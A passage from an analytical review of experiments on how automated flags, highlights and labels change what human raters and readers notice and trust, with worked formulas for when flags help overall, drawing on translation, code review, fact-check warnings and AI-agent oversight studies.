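- One saw highlights from a quality estimation model trained on errors that people had marked.
- One saw "oracle" highlights, which covered passages that at least two of three earlier translators had changed. The researchers treated these as the best highlights one could hope for.

Translators in this experiment corrected the text rather than rating it, so the main measure is how much they edited. The unhighlighted text needs its own baseline because good highlights cover the passages that most need editing.

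Sarti and colleagues dealt with this by projecting the highlights that one group had seen onto the edits of the translators who had seen none. They could then count how many of those edits fell inside and outside the highlights. They wanted to find out whether highlights mark passages that people would have edited anyway, but the method also provides a baseline for the unhighlighted text.

The published figures include P(E|H), the share of highlighted characters that translators edited, and a likelihood ratio, Λ, which compares that share with the share of unhighlighted characters they edited:

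Λ = P(E|H) ÷ P(E|not H).

Dividing the first figure by the second therefore gives the edit rate outside the highlights:

P(E|not H) = P(E|H) ÷ Λ.

For Dutch translators who saw oracle highlights, the rate is 0.26 ÷ 4.33, or about 6%. For those who saw none, projection gives 0.28 ÷ 2.55, or about 11%. The other rates are calculated the same way.

| Share of unhighlighted text that translators edited | Highlights not shown | Highlights shown |
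|---|---|---|
| **Italian, oracle** | 3% | 8% |
| **Italian, model uncertainty** | 4% | 11% |
| **Italian, trained model** | 4% | 14% |
| **Dutch, oracle** | 11% | 6% |
| **Dutch, model uncertainty** | 12% | 8% |
| **Dutch, trained model** | 12% | 7% |

The Dutch results seem to match the critics' prediction. The oracle highlights covered about 200 of every 1,000 characters. Translators who didn't see the highlights edited about 56 of those 200 characters and 88 of the other 800. Translators who saw them edited about 52 and 48. With the highlights, editing fell by almost half in the unmarked text and didn't increase in the marked text.

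In Italian, by contrast, translators with highlights edited more of both the highlighted and unhighlighted text. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural differences may affect how people respond to highlights.

Differences between individuals could also explain the contrast. Each baseline rests on only three translators, one fast, one average and one slow. In the published breakdown by speed, the Dutch fall occurred only in the average-speed group. The one Dutch translator in that group who saw no highlights changed 29% of the unhighlighted text in social media posts, compared with 4% for the fast translator and 14% for the slow one. In the fast and slow groups, highlights made little difference to the editing of unhighlighted text, or slightly increased it. The Dutch result may therefore be due more to one translator's heavy editing than to highlights. The Italian rise is somewhat more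 convincing because it appeared in all three speed groups, although each comparison there also depends on one person.

### More editing is not better checking

An edit may be a matter of taste or even introduce a mistake, so the Italian translators' edits don't show that they searched the unhighlighted text more carefully. Sarti and colleagues had other professionals count the errors left in a sample of the edited segments.

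| Major errors remaining (average) | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| **Before editing** | 55 | 39 |
| **Edited without highlights** | 19 | 24 |
| **Edited with oracle highlights** | 6 | 32 |
| **Edited with model-uncertainty highlights** | 42 | 18 |
| **Edited with trained-model highlights** | 28 | 30 |

Italian translators with model-uncertainty highlights edited far more than those without highlights, yet left more than twice as many major errors. The groups with oracle highlights had the best result in Italian and the worst in Dutch. In four of the six groups with highlights, more major errors remained than in the group without them. Each group had three translators, so much of this variation probably reflects who happened to be in which group. The counts also don't show whether the remaining errors had been highlighted.

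The researchers also seeded 13 critical errors in the text. In one, they removed the negation from a sentence reporting that a study had found no significant differences. Translators without highlights corrected 44% of these errors, compared with 60–63% for translators with highlights. This is good evidence that highlights help overall, but 62–100% of the critical errors were highlighted, depending on the method, so the improvement could come entirely from the highlighted ones.

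The published results only partly separate the highlighted errors from the others. They show whether each error was highlighted in Italian, in Dutch, in both or in neither, but they combine the corrections from the two languages. If an error was highlighted only in Dutch, readers cannot tell how many of the corrections came from Italian translators, who worked without the highlight. Only the four errors with no highlight in either language allow a clean comparison.

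| Error with no highlight in either language | Corrected by translators without highlights | Corrected by translators with highlights elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Added text, trained model** | 100% | 50% |
| **Wrong acronym, trained model** | 17% | 33% |
| **Another wrong acronym, trained model** | 0% | 25% |
| **The same acronym, oracle** | 0% | 58% |

The results for the added text fit the critics' prediction. All six translators without highlights corrected it, but only half of those who saw highlights on other text did. The results for the acronyms go against the prediction. The acronym in the last two rows was in the same segment as a second wrong acronym, which was highlighted in one of the languages. That highlight may have led translators to check both, as a colleague's comment on one bug can remind reviewers to look for another.

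Four cases with six translators each are far too few to settle the question, but they suggest that flags can make unflagged errors either easier or harder to find. An unflagged error may be easier to find if it resembles a flagged one nearby, and harder if it is of a different kind or further away.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how easy the unflagged errors were to see. Anyone who reads the sentence about squirrels will notice that something is wrong, but a function that uses base 8 looks normal until the reader works out that it should use base 16. The nonsense checks therefore show only whether translators read the unflagged words. People can miss even a conspicuous error, though, since Yeh and colleagues' participants often missed a deliberately conspicuous device when it was close to a cued tank.

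Text length matters for a similar reason. Translators with flags spent 52 seconds on each segment, and 18 words take only a few seconds to read, so they had time to reread the whole segment several times. Any unflagged error was also close to where they were already looking. In a 500-line program, a developer can check nine comments and barely look at most of the code. Raters can similarly check the flagged passages in a long AI-written report and barely look at the rest.

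The number of marks may also affect how far people search. ChatGPT supplied 8.8 issues per program, more than the 7.7 developers reported when working alone, so a developer who had checked its list could feel that the review was already thorough. In the complete-review condition, the comments raised only four issues, and developers reported about as many others as manual reviewers did. The translators in Riley and colleagues' experiment started with little more than a third of the errors they would usually mark, and they also kept searching.

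If people stop searching once a review looks about as full as usual, a long list of flags would discourage searching even when many errors remain. A survey respondent quoted in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) had a similar worry, that reviewers would assume the bot had already reported any other issue. The pattern could also arise because a longer list leaves fewer errors to find. None of these experiments varied the number of flags while keeping the remaining errors the same, so they can't separate the two explanations.

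People may also learn how much the flags miss. Translators who had to mark nearly two missed errors for every automatic mark could see that the marks were incomplete. Some translators in the study by Sarti and colleagues wrote that missed errors had led them to disregard the highlights and check every sentence. This would fit the laboratory search for the letter T, in which people stopped searching early only when the cues were usually right.

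General expertise can't explain much of the disagreement, because all four experiments used professionals. Habit might explain some of it. The translators who marked so many additional errors regularly annotate whole documents, so they had a routine to follow in unflagged text. Some of the developers had never worked with an automatic reviewer, and a few had never taken part in code review. Riley and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to less experienced annotators.

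The checks may have kept Zouhar and colleagues' translators alert. With 12 checks in every 100 segments, translators often came across obvious nonsense that the flagger had apparently missed, and some may have realised that it was a test. They accepted 84% of the flags in the documents just before a check and 73% in the documents just after one. Raters who rarely see the flagger make an obvious mistake might search unflagged text less carefully than these translators did.

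## Do readers take unflagged text as approved?

Even a rater who reads every unflagged sentence may trust the flagger to have marked every error. Some of that trust is justified, because if the flagger works better than chance, errors are less common in the unflagged text than in the text as a whole.

### How much trust is warranted

Suppose a text has 100 sentences and 10 of them are wrong. A flagger marks 7 of the wrong sentences and 9 of the correct ones. Of the 84 unflagged sentences, 3 are wrong, so an unflagged sentence has a 3.6% chance of being wrong, down from 10% before flagging. A weaker flagger might mark only 3 of the wrong sentences and the same 9 correct ones. Then 7 of the 88 unflagged sentences are wrong, and the chance falls only to 8.0%.

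In general,

share of unflagged sentences that are wrong = b(1 − r) ÷ [b(1 − r) + (1 − b)(1 − f)],

where b is the share of all sentences that are wrong, r is the flag recall and f is the share of correct sentences that carry a false flag. For the better flagger, this gives 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.81), or 3.6%. If a flagger marks correct and wrong sentences equally often, r equals f and the result is simply b, so the lack of a flag means nothing.

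A rater with the better flagger can therefore reasonably check unflagged sentences much less carefully. She trusts them too much only if she treats them as safer than they are, for example as if 1 in 100 were wrong. With the weaker flagger, she has reason to relax only slightly. So if an experiment finds that people trust unmarked items more when other items are marked, we still need to know how much more trust the marks justified before we can conclude that people trust the unmarked items too much.

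Raters can't easily judge how reliable unflagged text is, because they seldom learn about the errors they missed. If 10 of 100 sentences were wrong and a flagger marked 3 of them and nothing else, every flag a rater checked would be correct, but 7 of the 97 unflagged sentences would still be wrong.

The error rate in unflagged text can also vary widely between kinds of sentence. Suppose the 100 sentences consist of 80 statements of fact and 20 inferences, with five errors in each group. The better flagger catches all five factual errors but only two of the five bad inferences, and it wrongly flags seven correct facts and two correct inferences. All 68 unflagged facts are then correct, but 3 of the 16 unflagged inferences (19%) are wrong. A rater who assumed the overall rate of 3.6% for every unflagged sentence would trust the inferences far too much.

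Confirming that flagged sentences are wrong can give a rater reason to trust the rest of the text less. Suppose half of a model's reports have 2 errors in 100 sentences and the other half have 10, so a sentence from a random report has a 6% chance of being wrong. The weaker flagger marks 12 sentences in one report, and the rater confirms that three of them are wrong. The report must therefore be one with 10 errors, which leaves seven among the 88 unflagged sentences. An unflagged sentence now has an 8.0% chance of being wrong, up from 6% before she saw any flags.

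### Warnings on news headlines

The best-known evidence that marks raise trust in unmarked items comes from research on false news. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested whether warnings on some false headlines make people more likely to believe headlines without warnings. They began with a model of a reader who uses Bayes' rule to update her belief in a headline, based on her guesses about how likely fact-checkers are to have checked it and how often they make mistakes. If a headline has no warning, either nobody has checked it or someone has checked it and found it true. The second possibility should make her believe it a little more. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that this inference is "actually perfectly rational".

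In the first experiment, 5,271 American online workers rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. Some participants saw no warnings. For the others, six of the twelve false headlines carried the words "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", a label that Facebook had introduced. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the average rating of false headlines from 0.220 to 0.187. The average rating rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for false headlines without a warning, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. The rise was about a third as large as the warning's effect. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing warning meant, 21.5% said someone had checked the headline and verified it.

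In the second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. The mark was bolder this time, with the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. One group saw this stamp on 12 of 16 false headlines. Another group saw those stamps and also "TRUE" on 12 of 16 true headlines.

| Share of headlines people would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
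|---|---|---|---|
| **False, stamped** | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| **False, not stamped** | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| **True, stamped** | – | – | 46.0% |
| **True, not stamped** | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

When only "FALSE" stamps were used, people became more willing to share unstamped headlines, whether true or false. Adding "TRUE" stamps slightly reversed this effect, roughly as the model had predicted, because a missing stamp then meant only that nobody had checked the headline. With "FALSE" stamps alone, 38.3% of participants thought unstamped headlines had passed a check, compared with 16.0% with both kinds of stamp.

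*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes the implied truth effect as persisting even after the labelling policy is explained. But the explanation gave participants good reason to trust unstamped headlines more. Pennycook and colleagues had told them that fact-checkers had looked at 75% of the headlines, and the "FALSE"-only group knew that true headlines would not be stamped. Only 4 of that group's 20 unstamped headlines (20%) were false, compared with half of all the headlines. In the first experiment, 6 of the 18 headlines without a warning (33%) were false.

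Anyone who knew these figures should have trusted unmarked headlines much more, but average ratings in the first experiment rose by only about one hundredth of the scale. The ratings aren't probabilities, the participants didn't know how many false headlines had no warning, and many may not have noticed the warnings. Even so, these results show that people trust unmarked items more, and they provide no evidence that people trust them too much.

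Inferring that unflagged headlines have been approved can be reasonable and still do harm, because false headlines without a warning gain credibility along with the true ones. Pennycook and colleagues estimate that warnings will increase overall belief in false news if they reach fewer than a third of false headlines. They add that the effect may be smaller if people think most headlines go unchecked.

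Fact-checkers can't examine every headline, so readers have to guess whether anyone has checked one that carries no warning. A model that flags passages for raters, by contrast, normally processes the whole text. A rater who assumes that an unflagged sentence was checked is therefore usually right, but she may misjudge how good the check was. Telling her which sentences the model checked would not correct that mistake.

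### Labels on AI-made images

A newer experiment found that people gave unlabelled items unwarranted extra trust. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge the claims in 24 simulated social media posts. Half of the posts had an AI-made image and half had a human-made one, and half of the claims in each set were false. One group saw no labels, and a second saw "AI-Generated" on every AI-made image. In a third group, one in three posts was mislabelled, so some AI-made images had no label and some human-made ones did.

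The labels made people slightly better at rejecting false claims with AI-made images (84.9% correctly rejected with labels, 82.1% without). But people who saw labels were less likely to believe true claims with AI-made images and more likely to believe false claims with human-made ones. Labels did not change belief in true claims with human-made images. Overall, the labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones (d′ was 0.41 with labels and 0.47 without).

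In this experiment, labels were equally common on true and false claims (r equals f in the formula above), so a missing label gave no information about whether a claim was true. People may have applied a rule of thumb from everyday life, where AI-made images might accompany false claims more often. The effect was small, although the main analysis may understate it slightly because it combined the two groups with labels, so about one in six of the human-made images it covered were labeled by mistake.

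The labels described how the image was made, but participants had to judge whether the claim was true. Raters could make a similar mistake with a flagger that looks for only one kind of problem. If it checks only whether cited papers exist, an unflagged sentence could still misstate what its source found. A rater who takes the missing flag as approval of the whole sentence would wrongly assume that the flagger had checked this too.

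Marks can also make people more wary of everything around them. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found no sign that labels led people to judge all the posts more carefully. But they cite research by Hoes and colleagues in which three ways of countering misinformation reduced belief in false information and also made people more suspicious of accurate information. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence* describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with human-written Airbnb profiles. Telling participants that AI had written a profile lowered trust only when they believed they were seeing a mix of AI-written and human-written profiles. What people conclude from a mark, or from its absence, seems to depend on what they think the other items are.

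### Signs that an answer has passed a check

In the highlighting experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, described earlier, coloured facts made students more likely to accept both correct and wrong answers. They also decided faster, in 47 seconds on average instead of 62. A rough calculation from their average accuracy gives a d′ of 1.1 with highlights and 1.4 without, so the highlights seem to have made them slightly worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

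Part of this difference may come from the scoring. When a student ran out of time, Nguyen and colleagues counted it as judging the answer "incorrect". This would have raised the accuracy of students without highlights, who were slower, on wrong answers and lowered it on correct ones. But these students rejected 17 percentage points more of the wrong answers and only 6 points more of the correct ones. Timeouts could explain the whole gap only if they were much more common on wrong answers.

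One wrong answer that students accepted shows how highlights can mislead. The question was how many field goals a kicker had scored in the last quarter of an American football game. The passage described one from 46 yards, one from 19 yards and, a few sentences later, one from 37 yards. The model counted only the first two and answered "two". The third was not highlighted, so a student who looked up only the highlighted facts would have found both in the passage and seen no problem.

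Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still raise people's overall accuracy by about 3 percentage points on common tests, because the models they tested are usually right. By their figures, highlights help whenever more than about 75% of a model's answers are correct. But that gain comes from people accepting more of the correct answers, which is of little use to a developer who pays raters to find errors.

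This experiment is only indirect evidence about flags, because the students placed their extra trust in the marked facts and the answer those facts supported. For flags to increase trust in unmarked text, readers have to infer something about the flagger. People could trust highlighted evidence too much without making that inference.

An experiment by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) is somewhat closer, because it involved a second AI that supposedly checked the first one's work. They asked 162 people to judge 15 short answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about wildlife conservation. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three paragraphs most closely related to each answer, and a third saw an explanation from a "different AI". The researchers had in fact instructed this AI to justify the answer, although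 it sometimes objected instead.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Second AI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answers accepted (70% were correct)** | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| **Wrong answers detected (implied by the averages)** | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |
| **Trust in the AI that gave the answers, out of 7** | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| **Trust in the supporting material, out of 7** | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

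People who saw explanations accepted far more answers than they should have. They trusted the AI that produced the answers more than the other groups did, although they trusted the explanations no more than those groups trusted the article or the paragraphs. The effect was strongest for answers that summarised several parts of an article, such as its main finding, and weak for simple ones, such as where a study took place. The group with three paragraphs couldn't open the article either, yet it accepted the fewest answers, so a lack of other material can't fully explain the result.

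If raters think of a flagger as a second AI that has checked the text, they could trust unflagged sentences more, just as they could trust an answer more when an explanation argues for it. The effect of a missing flag is probably smaller, though, because it is a much weaker endorsement than an explanation.

### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

Marks can also make people more confident in their judgments without making the judgments better. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how people check the work of Magentic-UI, an AI agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and keeps a long record of its steps, with screenshots. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six runs, the agent estimated the youth price because it couldn't find the real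 one, and only three of the people checking these runs noticed.

A second study tested three shorter summaries of the record. Participants detected 39% of wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. The tasks differed between the summaries, which may explain part of this gap. People who wrongly accepted a result often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

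For the final study, the researchers built an interface around the list. A green tick, yellow question mark or red cross showed whether the agent had met each requirement, with links to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve employees of a large technology company each judged four results with this interface and four with the plain record. Half the results were wrong. The published averages imply the following counts.

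| | Plain record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong results detected** | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| **Correct results accepted** | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| **Average time to detect a wrong result** | 271 s | 230 s |
| **Confidence after detecting a wrong result, out of 7** | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| **Confidence after accepting a wrong result, out of 7** | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| **Confidence after accepting a correct result, out of 7** | 5.0 | 4.7 |

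People detected wrong results faster with the new interface, but they didn't detect more of them. With the plain record, they were noticeably less sure of results they accepted wrongly than of those they accepted rightly, but with the new interface they were equally sure of both. In everyday use, low confidence might prompt someone to check again or ask a colleague, and the new interface seems to have removed that signal.

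With twelve participants, these differences are uncertain. The rise in confidence after a missed error could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to very large, and the gain in speed could be due to chance.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to the confidence. The ticks were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement it mistakenly reported as met also got one. One participant said the tick made the system seem "100% confident". The yellow and red symbols worked more like flags, but they appeared alongside the ticks, so the study can't show what people would conclude from the absence of a warning alone.

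A few comments suggest that the absence of marks can also make readers suspicious. When the interface listed few assumptions or none, two participants worried that it had left something out. They seem to have expected any task of this kind to involve some assumptions. A rater who knows that long reports nearly always contain errors might react the same way to a page with no flags.

### What raters believe about unflagged sentences

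Few studies, if any, seem to measure directly how far raters believe unflagged sentences. Researchers seldom measure belief in related work either. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of people using AI systems that may give false information. It distinguishes skepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) from verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but only two examined skepticism. Blanchard and colleagues point out that researchers often infer a change in skepticism from a change in reliance.

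The same problem affects the experiments with flags, including the one with seeded nonsense, because a missed error doesn't show whether the rater trusted the flagger or skimmed the sentence.

Researchers could measure this more directly by asking some raters how likely an unflagged sentence is to be wrong, and asking others about the same sentence on a page without flags. They could then use the formula above to check whether the difference between the two groups' estimates was justified. In the earlier example, an estimate of 4% for an unflagged sentence would be about right with the better flagger but half the true figure with the weaker one.

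Asking about a particular sentence may itself make a rater doubt it. According to research that Blanchard and colleagues cite, people seldom judge whether something is true unless prompted. Unlike most participants in the experiments on headlines and chatbots, raters have the job of finding errors, so they may start out more sceptical. If they do, those experiments overstate how readily raters take a missing flag as approval.

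## How accurate flags must be to help overall

Flags can lead raters to find more of the flagged errors but miss more of the unflagged ones. Whether raters find more errors in total depends on the size of each effect and on flag recall, the share of errors that the flagger marks.

### The break-even rule

Let b be the share of all errors that raters find without flags. With flags on the page, they find a share a of the flagged errors and a share u of the unflagged ones. If flag recall is R, the total share they find with flags is

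R·a + (1 − R)·u.

Flags help when this total exceeds b. Collecting the terms in R gives R(a − u) > b − u, so flags help when

R > (b − u) ÷ (a − u),

provided that a is above b and b is above u. If raters find unflagged errors as often as they find errors on a clean page, there is no loss to make up, and flags help at any recall.

Suppose raters find 60% of errors when the interface has no flags. When it has flags, they find 90% of flagged errors and 40% of unflagged ones. The break-even recall, the share of errors that must be flagged for raters to find as many as they would without flags, is then (0.60 − 0.40) ÷ (0.90 − 0.40), or 40%.

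| Flag recall | Flagged errors found | Unflagged errors found | Total found, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No flags** | – | – | 60 |
| **30%** | 27 of 30 | 28 of 70 | 55 |
| **40%** | 36 of 40 | 24 of 60 | 60 |
| **70%** | 63 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 75 |

The threshold is sensitive to how raters behave. It rises to 67% if they confirm only 70% of flagged errors, and falls to 14% if they confirm 90% but still find 55% of the unflagged errors.

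Two experiments described earlier give measured values for all three shares. In the search for the letter T, people found 63% of targets without circles, 89% of circled targets and 42% of targets when the circle was elsewhere, which puts the break-even at about 45%. The medical students caught 51% of dangerous drugs without alerts, 92% with a correct alert and 22% when the alert was on a safe drug, which puts it at about 41%. Developers found about half of the seeded errors whether they started from ChatGPT's code review or worked alone, so the review's recall of 42% was apparently close to the break-even too. The tasks differ too much for this agreement to mean much. But some of the translation detectors covered only 36–49% of errors, so a flagger's developer can't assume that its recall is safely above the break-even.

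### Why the threshold moves

The calculation treats a and u as fixed, but they can change with the flagger's recall. When the circles marked only 25% of the targets, people searched the rest of the image almost as well as they did without circles, and found 67% of all targets. If they had behaved as they did with the more reliable circles, they would have found only about 54%. A weak flagger may therefore do less harm than the rule predicts if raters realise it is weak, and a strong one may help less than expected because raters stop looking elsewhere. Raters seldom learn which errors they missed, though, so they may go on trusting a weak flagger.

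Recall can also fall as the model being checked improves. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of automatic checkers used in training. One checker that worked without a reference answer rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. In the example above, such a drop would make a useful flagger harmful, unless raters working alone also found far fewer of the stronger model's errors.

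Published recall figures may also be too high. Trębacz and colleagues tested OpenAI's code reviewer on problems that people had already confirmed, and they acknowledge that such a test can't assess new findings. It also leaves out errors that both people and models overlook. The reviewer recovered more of the known problems in human-written code than in AI-written code, and raters mostly see AI-written code.

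If flaggers tend to miss errors that people also find hard, as ChatGPT may have done in code review, flags do less harm than the difference between b and u suggests. With the flagger that has 70% recall, raters find 12 of the 30 unflagged errors. If they would have found 18 of these without flags, the flags make them miss 6, but if they would have found only 12 anyway, the flags make them miss none. Raters find 75 errors in total in both cases, but a better interface could recover six more only in the first.

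A flagger may miss serious errors more often than minor ones. Suppose 80 of the 100 errors are minor and 20 are serious, and the flagger marks 64 of the minor ones but only 6 of the serious ones. Its overall recall is still 70%, and raters find 64 minor errors instead of 48, but they find 11 serious errors instead of 12. If a serious error matters more than 16 times as much as a minor one, the flags do more harm than good. A flagger that catches wrong dates but misses bad arguments could easily produce this pattern, so recall on serious errors needs to pass the threshold separately.

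### The cost of false flags

The break-even rule counts the errors raters find but not the correct passages they report as wrong. Suppose the flagger with 70% recall also marks 100 correct passages, and raters wrongly report 5 of them without flags and 20 with flags. The flags then add 15 false reports, as many as the additional errors they help raters find.

False flags also take time to dismiss. Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for deciding whether a code reviewer should show a finding. With p for the probability that the finding is correct, its expected value is

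p × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm).

This is positive when

p > (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (cost saved + cost of a false alarm).

Suppose a finding takes 5 minutes to check and a false alarm does harm equivalent to losing another 10 minutes. If catching the bug saves an hour, the finding is worth showing when it has more than a 21% chance of being correct. If catching it saves only 10 minutes, the chance must exceed 75%. Trębacz and colleagues note that even a correct comment can have negative value, such as one about a typo in a personal research notebook.

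The formula treats each finding separately. If a flag also leads a rater to overlook errors elsewhere, even a correct flag does some harm that the formula leaves out, so the p required for flagging should be higher.

### Highlights of controlled quality

Ramírez and colleagues varied the quality of the marks on a text, although they used relevance highlights instead of flags. Crowd workers answered one yes-or-no question about each document. The question was whether the study involved older adults (135 research abstracts), whether it involved technology for online social interaction (another 150 abstracts), or whether the product was a book (400 Amazon reviews).

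The highlights came from other workers, who had marked passages to justify their own answers. Two researchers sorted these passages by usefulness, from good to bad, with bad ones being those that could lead a worker to the wrong answer. Four groups of workers saw good highlights on 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the documents and neutral or bad highlights on the rest. A fifth group saw everyone's highlights combined, and a sixth saw no highlights. In all, 1,337 workers made 14,085 judgments.

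| | Older adults | Social technology | Book reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Median accuracy, plain text** | 67% | 67% | 94% |
| **Median accuracy, all highlights useful** | 78% | 67% | 94% |
| **Median time, plain text** | 12.8 s | 32.5 s | 15.6 s |
| **Shortest median time in any highlighted group** | 12.4 s | 18.5 s | 9.5 s |

No group with highlights was significantly more accurate than the group with plain text. Even the 11-point difference for older adults could be due to chance. But poor highlights lowered accuracy on the book reviews, where workers in the 33% group were significantly less accurate than those in every other group.

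Good highlights mainly saved time. Ramírez and colleagues call highlight quality promising when 66% to 100% of documents have useful highlights, because workers decided faster in that range on two of the three datasets. This share of documents is closer to precision than to recall, though it is easy to misread as a target for flag recall.

Workers whose highlights were all useless were often faster than those in the 33% group. Ramírez and colleagues suspect that these workers noticed and began to ignore the highlights. If so, a flagger that is right a third of the time could waste more of a rater's time than one that is nearly always wrong, because the rater can't safely ignore it.

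Misleading highlights lowered F1 scores far more than uninformative ones. On the social technology abstracts, the F1 score was 0.72 with plain text and 0.68–0.70 on documents with neutral highlights. On documents with bad highlights, it fell to 0.18–0.55, depending on the group. Some of this drop may come from the documents themselves, since confusing abstracts are more likely to get bad highlights.

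A second experiment used long abstracts and showed useful highlights on 83% of them. The highlights cut median decision time by 34% in a longer task and by 44% when each page held six abstracts, but median accuracy stayed at 67%. With six abstracts per page, 41% of workers who saw highlights went ahead with the task, compared with 23% of those who saw plain text. The workers who went ahead without highlights may therefore have been more committed, which could hide an improvement in accuracy from the highlights.

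The third experiment, with 8,129 judgments from 1,035 workers, tested highlights chosen by two summarising models and one question-answering model. Between 18% and 62% of these highlights were useful, depending on the model and dataset. None of the three models' highlights improved accuracy significantly, and all three sets gave lower F1 scores than plain text on every dataset. When the researchers kept only the good machine highlights, the F1 score rose slightly above plain text on the older-adults dataset (0.863 against 0.858) but stayed below it on the other two.

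The question-answering model searched for supporting evidence even in documents that had none, so it sometimes highlighted a misleading passage. A flagger that always marks something would similarly put false flags on texts without errors. All three models date from 2019 or earlier, and current ones would probably choose better passages.

Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) caution in their data note, *Crowdsourced dataset to study the generation and impact of text highlighting*, that they tested only two types of classification task. For flags, the bigger difference is that a worker can often answer a classification question from one good sentence and safely skip the rest, while a rater who has confirmed one error still has to look for others.

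### False alarms and misses

Research on automated alarms compares false alarms, which correspond to false flags, with misses, which correspond to unflagged errors. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students follow a moving target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge. The students had to report a failure whenever the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. Some had no help, and others heard an alarm from an automated aid.

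| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of failures that set off the alarm** | – | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| **Share of alarms that were correct** | – | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| **Students' ability to detect failures (d′)** | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| **Average time to report a failure** | 0.8 s | 0.4 s | 1.9 s | 0.9 s |

Both imperfect aids were correct in 60% of trials, but false alarms hurt students' performance more than missed failures did. Of the two groups, only students with the false-alarm aid did significantly worse than students with no aid. The other aid missed four in five failures, but students using it overlooked only 5% of those.

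This is encouraging for flaggers with low recall, but the students had two advantages over most raters. They knew in advance which kind of mistake their aid made, and the screen showed them after every trial whether they had been right. Each group also started with only eight students, and the researchers excluded one student from the group whose aid missed failures.

The false alarms also affected what students did when no alarm had sounded. Their aid never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until they heard an alarm. But their joystick performance suffered even before any alarm, which suggests that they kept watching the gauge. Dixon and colleagues think that conspicuous false alarms may reduce trust in an aid as a whole. The students' extra checking was wasted, but a rater whose flagger also misses errors could benefit from being more suspicious of unflagged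 text. False flags might therefore raise u, while also taking up her time and making her less willing to take correct flags seriously.

Other experiments conflict on whether false alarms or misses are worse. In a study described in Schuler's *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024), student pilots performed better with an aid that made four false alarms for every miss than with one that made equal numbers of each. In another study, by Gérard and Manzey, people responded more strongly to misses. Their willingness to follow an alarm without checking it fell by about 25% when the share of correct alarms dropped from 90% to 70%, and their willingness to trust silence fell by the same amount when the share of correct silences dropped only from 98% to 93%.

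Manzey and colleagues found that many people ignored an unreliable alarm when they couldn't check it, but far fewer did once they could. People started ignoring alarms again when a second task became more demanding. Raters can usually check a flag against the text or a source, so false flags may not lead them to dismiss all flags unless they are short of time.

The best-known threshold for automated aids comes from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon. According to Schuler, they pooled 35 results from 20 studies and found that people did better with an aid than alone when it was at least about 70% reliable, and worse when it was less reliable. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) adds that people may keep depending on an aid that is less than about 75% reliable, even when they would do better to ignore it.

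These figures don't apply to flag recall, because reliability here means the share of all the aid's judgments that are correct, including when it leaves a sentence unflagged. If 5 of 100 sentences are wrong, a flagger that never marks anything is 95% reliable but has zero recall. The flagger in the 40-sentence report described earlier was right about 35 sentences, so it was 88% reliable even though it missed 40% of the errors.

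In Schuler's analysis of 22 studies, people who had a second task generally stopped checking alarms and trusted them blindly when about 70% were correct. They did the same with silences when about 60% were correct, though this figure is rough because only two of the studies reported how often people checked silences. Most sentences in a long text are correct, so even a poor flagger's silences are usually right. In the 40-sentence report, 94% of the unflagged sentences were correct. Raters who behaved like the people in these studies would hardly check unflagged text, whether the flagger had caught most of the errors or only a few.

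### Flagging much or flagging little

A developer can usually choose how readily a flagger marks passages. With CriticGPT, for example, a larger length bonus produces more highlights but also more false claims. Longer critiques typically score better on completeness, so McAleese and colleagues had contractors rate invented bugs and nitpicks separately.

Trębacz and colleagues favour precision in their reviewer for human developers, because people stop using a noisy tool. For the automatic checks they use to train code-writing models, they favour recall, since nobody has to read the false alarms. Raters who produce training data fall between these two cases, because their time and patience are limited but any error they miss may affect the model.

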